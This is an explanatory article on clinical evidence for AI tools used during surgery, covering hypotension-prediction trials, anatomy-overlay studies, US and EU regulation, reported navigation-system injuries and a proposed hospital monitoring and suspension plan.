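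Khan and colleagues followed DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline for reporting early clinical studies of AI decision support. Under the guideline, researchers should report who used the system and how, what they changed during the study, how often users and the system agreed, and what errors occurred. These details let another hospital judge whether the results might apply in its own theatres. Following the guideline doesn't make a small study more conclusive, and only four people, all members of the surgical team, rated the London system. They gave it 78 out of 100 for usability and 4.3 out of 7 for trust. That level of trust seems appropriate, since the network had missed most of the carotid in testing.

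The next stage in London is a series of about 20–30 operations with more surgical teams, followed by a study at several hospitals. The Pituitary Foundation, in an article Marcus co-wrote, says there is no evidence yet that the system reduces complications.

Other early studies have the same limits. Zhang and colleagues used their network during 15 stomach operations. Two patients had complications (an infection and abdominal bleeding), but neither needed another operation. Surgeons rated their workload at 26.7 out of 100, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that the system did not substantially increase it. But they did not compare this score with workload in operations without AI. In the simulated pituitary operations described earlier, a similar score (26.4) was an increase of about 4 points.

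### A blood pressure warning that did not protect kidneys

The best evidence on whether a predictive system used during surgery helps patients comes from the Hypotension Prediction Index, a commercial product. It analyses the shape of the pressure wave in an artery and gives a number from 0 to 100 meant to show how likely low blood pressure is, defined as a mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. The index uses logistic regression, but the same tests would apply to a neural network.

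*Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of 917 patients who were older or had serious illnesses, at 28 hospitals in Spain and Jordan. In one group, an index above 80 prompted the anaesthetist to consider fluids or drugs according to a set protocol. In the other, anaesthetists used any monitoring they preferred except the index.

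| Outcome | With the index | Usual care | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or severe kidney injury within 7 days | 6.1% | 7.0% | 0.89 (0.54–1.49) |
| Any complication | 31.9% | 29.7% | 1.08 (0.85–1.37) |
| Death within 30 days | 1.1% | 0.9% | 1.35 (0.36–5.10) |

The trial found no benefit, but it can't rule one out. The interval for kidney injury runs from a reduction of nearly half to an increase of about half. If the true rates matched those observed, a trial would need about 12,000 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting even a fall from 7% to 3.5% would take about 630 patients per group.

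Smaller trials show that using the index can reduce low blood pressure itself. *Effectiveness of the hypotension prediction index in non-cardiac surgeries* pools 11 randomised trials and finds that episodes of low pressure were shorter and less frequent with the index, with no significant difference in kidney injury. *Year in Review 2025* describes a trial of 150 lung surgery patients in which the index group also had fewer and shorter episodes. Kidney injury was no less common with the index (5 of 75 patients) than without it (3 of 71).

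Treating low blood pressure did not protect the kidneys, possibly for several reasons. Low pressure may partly be a sign that a patient is already very ill, in which case raising it would not remove the cause of the injury. The improvement in pressure may also be too small to matter. In *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm*, a trial of 99 patients, the median shortfall below 65 mmHg, averaged over the whole operation, fell from 0.50 to 0.16 mmHg. Patients in the index group also had more high blood pressure and received more of a drug that narrows blood vessels, which could itself do some harm.

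The large trial recorded neither blood pressure during surgery nor how closely anaesthetists followed the protocol, so it is unclear whether the index failed to prevent low pressure or whether preventing it didn't help. Future trials should record when the system gave a warning, what the clinician did, whether the measurement changed and what happened to the patient.

### Whether the index adds anything to current blood pressure

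Critics argue that the index mostly repeats what the blood pressure monitor already shows. *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* explains that the index's developers used outcome information when selecting the training data. If the examples without low pressure all come from patients whose pressure is comfortably high, a model can separate the two groups using current pressure alone, and its accuracy in training will look better than it would on ordinary patients. In a study of 100 surgical patients, the correlation between the index and current pressure was 0.99, where 1 would mean they ranked every moment identically.

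*The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension* (Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues, 2025) compared the index with simple pressure alarms in 91 patients in Amsterdam, who had 448 episodes of low pressure. Clinicians could not see the index during the operations, so this was effectively a silent test.

| Alert | Average warning | Alerts followed by low pressure | Episodes missed |
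|---|---|---|---|
| Index at 85 or more for 40 seconds | 2.6 minutes | 56% | 1.1% |
| Index at 85 or more, immediate | 2.4 minutes | 31% | 1.1% |
| Pressure below 72 mmHg, immediate | 2.2 minutes | 27% | 0.8% |
| Pressure below 75 mmHg, immediate | 3.5 minutes | 20% | 3.0% |

Most of the index's clear advantage in the first row seems to come from a delay that any monitor could apply. Its alert had to persist for 40 seconds, which filters out brief dips. When Rellum and colleagues applied the same delay to the pressure alarms, the differences largely disappeared. They caution that clinicians have not yet tested the delayed pressure alarm in a trial.

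These results also show why nobody should read the index as a percentage. If 85 meant an 85% chance of low pressure, at least 85% of the alerts would be correct, but only 31% of the immediate ones were. The team counted an alert as correct only if it stayed on until the pressure fell. Counting any fall within 20 minutes could give a higher figure.

A new system should have to outperform both usual care and the simplest alternative. For the index, this would take a trial with three groups: usual care, a delayed pressure alarm with a treatment protocol, and the index with the same protocol. Without the alarm group, a trial that found a benefit could not show whether the prediction added anything to the protocol.

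### Trials of anatomy overlays

Randomised evidence on overlays is at a much earlier stage. A trial in Toronto is testing GoNoGoNet, the network that marks safe and unsafe areas in gallbladder surgery, together with a second network. According to FindATrial's *AI to improve safety during laparoscopic gallbladder removal*, 50 patients at two hospitals have surgery with or without live guidance. The main outcome is how often surgeons achieve the critical view of safety, judged by experts who watch the videos without knowing whether guidance was used. Researchers also check patients' records after 30 days. BiotechHunter's *AI and Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* lists 70 participants and a planned end date of July 2026.

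The critical view is a sensible first outcome, but the trial can't show whether the networks prevent bile duct injuries. At a rate of 0.3%, 50 operations would produce an average of 0.15 injuries. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.3% to 0.15%, researchers would need about 15,700 patients in each group. Such a trial is possible only if many hospitals take part and collect most of the data automatically. Otherwise, the case for an overlay will depend on evidence that it improves the view and separate evidence that a better view means fewer injuries. The experience with blood pressure shows that this kind of indirect reasoning can fail.

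Non-randomised comparisons are easier to run. *Intraoperative real-time recognition of dissectible layers by artificial intelligence* compared hernia operations with and without a live overlay from the EUREKA family of systems, after matching patients on recorded features. Operations with the overlay were shorter, and complications did not increase. However, surgeons may have used the overlay on days when an experienced team was available, or they may have become faster over the same period for other reasons.

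Hospitals are already using these systems without waiting for trials. LNWH's *Eureka moment for surgeon* quotes a surgeon at St Mark's, a bowel hospital in London, who compared the Eureka system to an "extra arm". A surgeon's enthusiasm is a reason to test a system properly, but it can't replace the test.

### When US law treats advice as a medical device

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 takes some decision support out of US medical device regulation. The software has to meet four conditions:

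- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from measuring equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations.

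Networks that read surgical video fail the first condition, however well their output is explained, and so do programs that analyse the pressure wave in an artery. A model that uses only a patient's record, such as MySurgeryRisk, could meet all four conditions, depending mostly on whether a surgeon can really review the basis of its advice.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets these conditions in guidance revised in January 2026. It recommends that developers describe in plain language the software's inputs, logic, underlying data and validation results. The FDA treats software meant for time-critical decisions as failing the fourth condition, because a clinician who has to act at once has no time for an independent review. Software that warns of a haemorrhage would therefore fail this condition even if the warning came with an excellent explanation.

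Software that fails a condition is a device. It isn't banned, but the developer may need FDA authorisation before selling it. Guidance is not binding law, but a developer who ignores it takes a considerable risk.

The London team retrained its network between operations, which was appropriate in a study, but a company selling the same system in the US could not freely do this after authorisation, because a significant change can require a new application. US law lets the FDA approve a plan in advance that specifies the changes and how the company will test each one. This is a good model for hospitals too, because a supplier's update can change how often predictions made with 90% confidence are correct.

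### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body has to assess under EU device rules. Most software that guides surgery will qualify. The developer of a high-risk system has to manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable training data, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logs and monitor performance after sale. The instructions have to state the system's accuracy and known limitations.

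The Act also requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it. They must be able to interpret its output, ignore or override that output, and stop the system, and they should be aware of automation bias. Hospitals must follow the instructions, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. If a hospital has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities.

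The Act as adopted in 2024 applies the high-risk duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but the EU has since moved to postpone this to 2 August 2028. Developers should check the current consolidated text before planning around either date. The EU's device rules apply in the meantime. The London hospital comes under British device law instead.

None of these provisions requires a system to display its confidence, or specifies how closely a displayed confidence must match the results. A supplier could meet the Act's duty to declare accuracy by giving an average Dice score, which doesn't measure whether outlines marked 90% are right 90% of the time. A regulator reviewing a device can still ask for evidence of calibration, especially if the device displays a percentage. But a hospital should not assume that a legally marketed system has passed a calibration test. It can make a reliability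 diagram from its own cases a condition of purchase, and require the supplier to repeat the test after every update.

### Reported injuries and what caused them

Reuters reported in February 2026 on the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus surgery. Its maker added AI in 2021. Before that, the FDA had received seven malfunction reports and one injury report. Afterwards, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were reportedly injured up to November 2025. Most of these injuries allegedly involved wrong information about an instrument's position. Reported injuries include a leak of fluid from around the brain, a puncture of the base of the skull, and two strokes after damage to an artery.

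Nobody has shown that the AI caused these injuries. Reports to the FDA are unverified, often incomplete and can't establish a cause. The company that now owns the system says there is no credible evidence of a link. The increase could reflect more operations, a longer period or more willingness to report, and a rate can't be calculated because the figures don't include the total number of operations. Navigation systems without AI can also show the wrong position, for example if a tracking sensor moves.

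The reports are still serious enough to justify an investigation, and they show what evidence a hospital would need after an injury. Investigators would have to know which software version was running, what was on the screen, whether the surgeon was looking at it and what the surgeon did next. They could then replay the recording through the same version to see whether the error recurs, and compare the position shown on the screen with the patient's scans. Without those records, nobody will be able to settle a dispute between the supplier and the surgeon over who or what was to blame.

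### A monitoring plan

For every operation, including those in which the system fails to start, the hospital should log:

- the software version, camera and type of operation
- the video, the output and the confidence shown at each moment
- when the surgeon turned the display on and off
- delays, freezes and failed starts
- whether the surgeon followed or overruled the advice, and why
- the laboratory diagnosis where relevant, and complications within 30 days

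Recording equipment such as the Operating Room Black Box, which captures video, sound and patients' vital signs in the theatre, could supply much of this automatically. Staff may reasonably worry that managers will use the recordings against them, so the hospital should agree beforehand who can see the recordings, how long it will keep them and whether anyone can use them in disciplinary cases.

A reviewer who did not help build the system should check a random sample of the moments when the display was on. Checking only the operations that went badly would miss errors that surgeons happened to catch. The sample should also include some moments when the display was off, to show what the network would have missed.

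The table suggests when to stop. The numbers are examples, and each hospital should set its own before the first operation.

| What happens | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The display freezes, lags visibly or will not start | Finish the operation without it | The operating surgeon |
| The system marks an artery as a safe place to cut | Suspend it for all patients until someone has reviewed the video | The safety lead |
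| Four or more dangerous outlines in 50 operations | Suspend it and look for a common cause | The safety lead |
| Outputs marked 90% prove right less than 80% of the time, in a sample large enough to exclude chance | Hide the percentage, then recalibrate and retest | The safety lead, with a statistician |
| A new software version, camera or type of operation | Return to silent running | The hospital's device committee |
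| A serious injury while the display is in use | Suspend it, preserve the records and report the injury | The safety lead |

The outline over the carotid in the first London operation would have led to a suspension under the second rule. The team did change the network before it next ran successfully.

A rule based on counts is much more likely to catch a large deterioration than a small one. Suppose dangerous outlines normally occur in 2% of operations, and the rule raises an alarm when there are four or more in 50 operations. The chance of a false alarm in any 50 operations is about 2%. If the rate rises to 10%, the rule has about a 75% chance of detecting the change in the next 50 operations, but if the rate only doubles to 4%, the chance is 14%. Pooling results from several hospitals would detect smaller changes sooner, provided they all use the same version of the network and the same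 definitions.

Complications are too rare to serve as the main warning, as explained earlier for bile duct injuries. The hospital should still track them, because a system could meet every technical standard and leave patients no better off. When a device may have caused or contributed to a death, US hospitals have to report it to the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. Serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to have the same deadline but go to the manufacturer. Because a possible contribution is enough to require a report, staff should not wait for proof that the AI was at fault.

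Any member of the surgical team should be able to ask for the display to be turned off, and the operating surgeon should be able to do so without giving a reason. A named clinician, the safety lead, should be able to suspend the system across the hospital immediately and without anyone else's approval. This person should neither have developed the system nor depend on its success for research or income. In early studies the surgeon is often also one of the inventors, as in London, which helps with fixing faults but makes the surgeon a poor choice to decide whether to continue. Restarting the system should require a written explanation of the fault, a test of the corrected version on the cases that went wrong and on a fixed set of others, and the agreement of the device committee.
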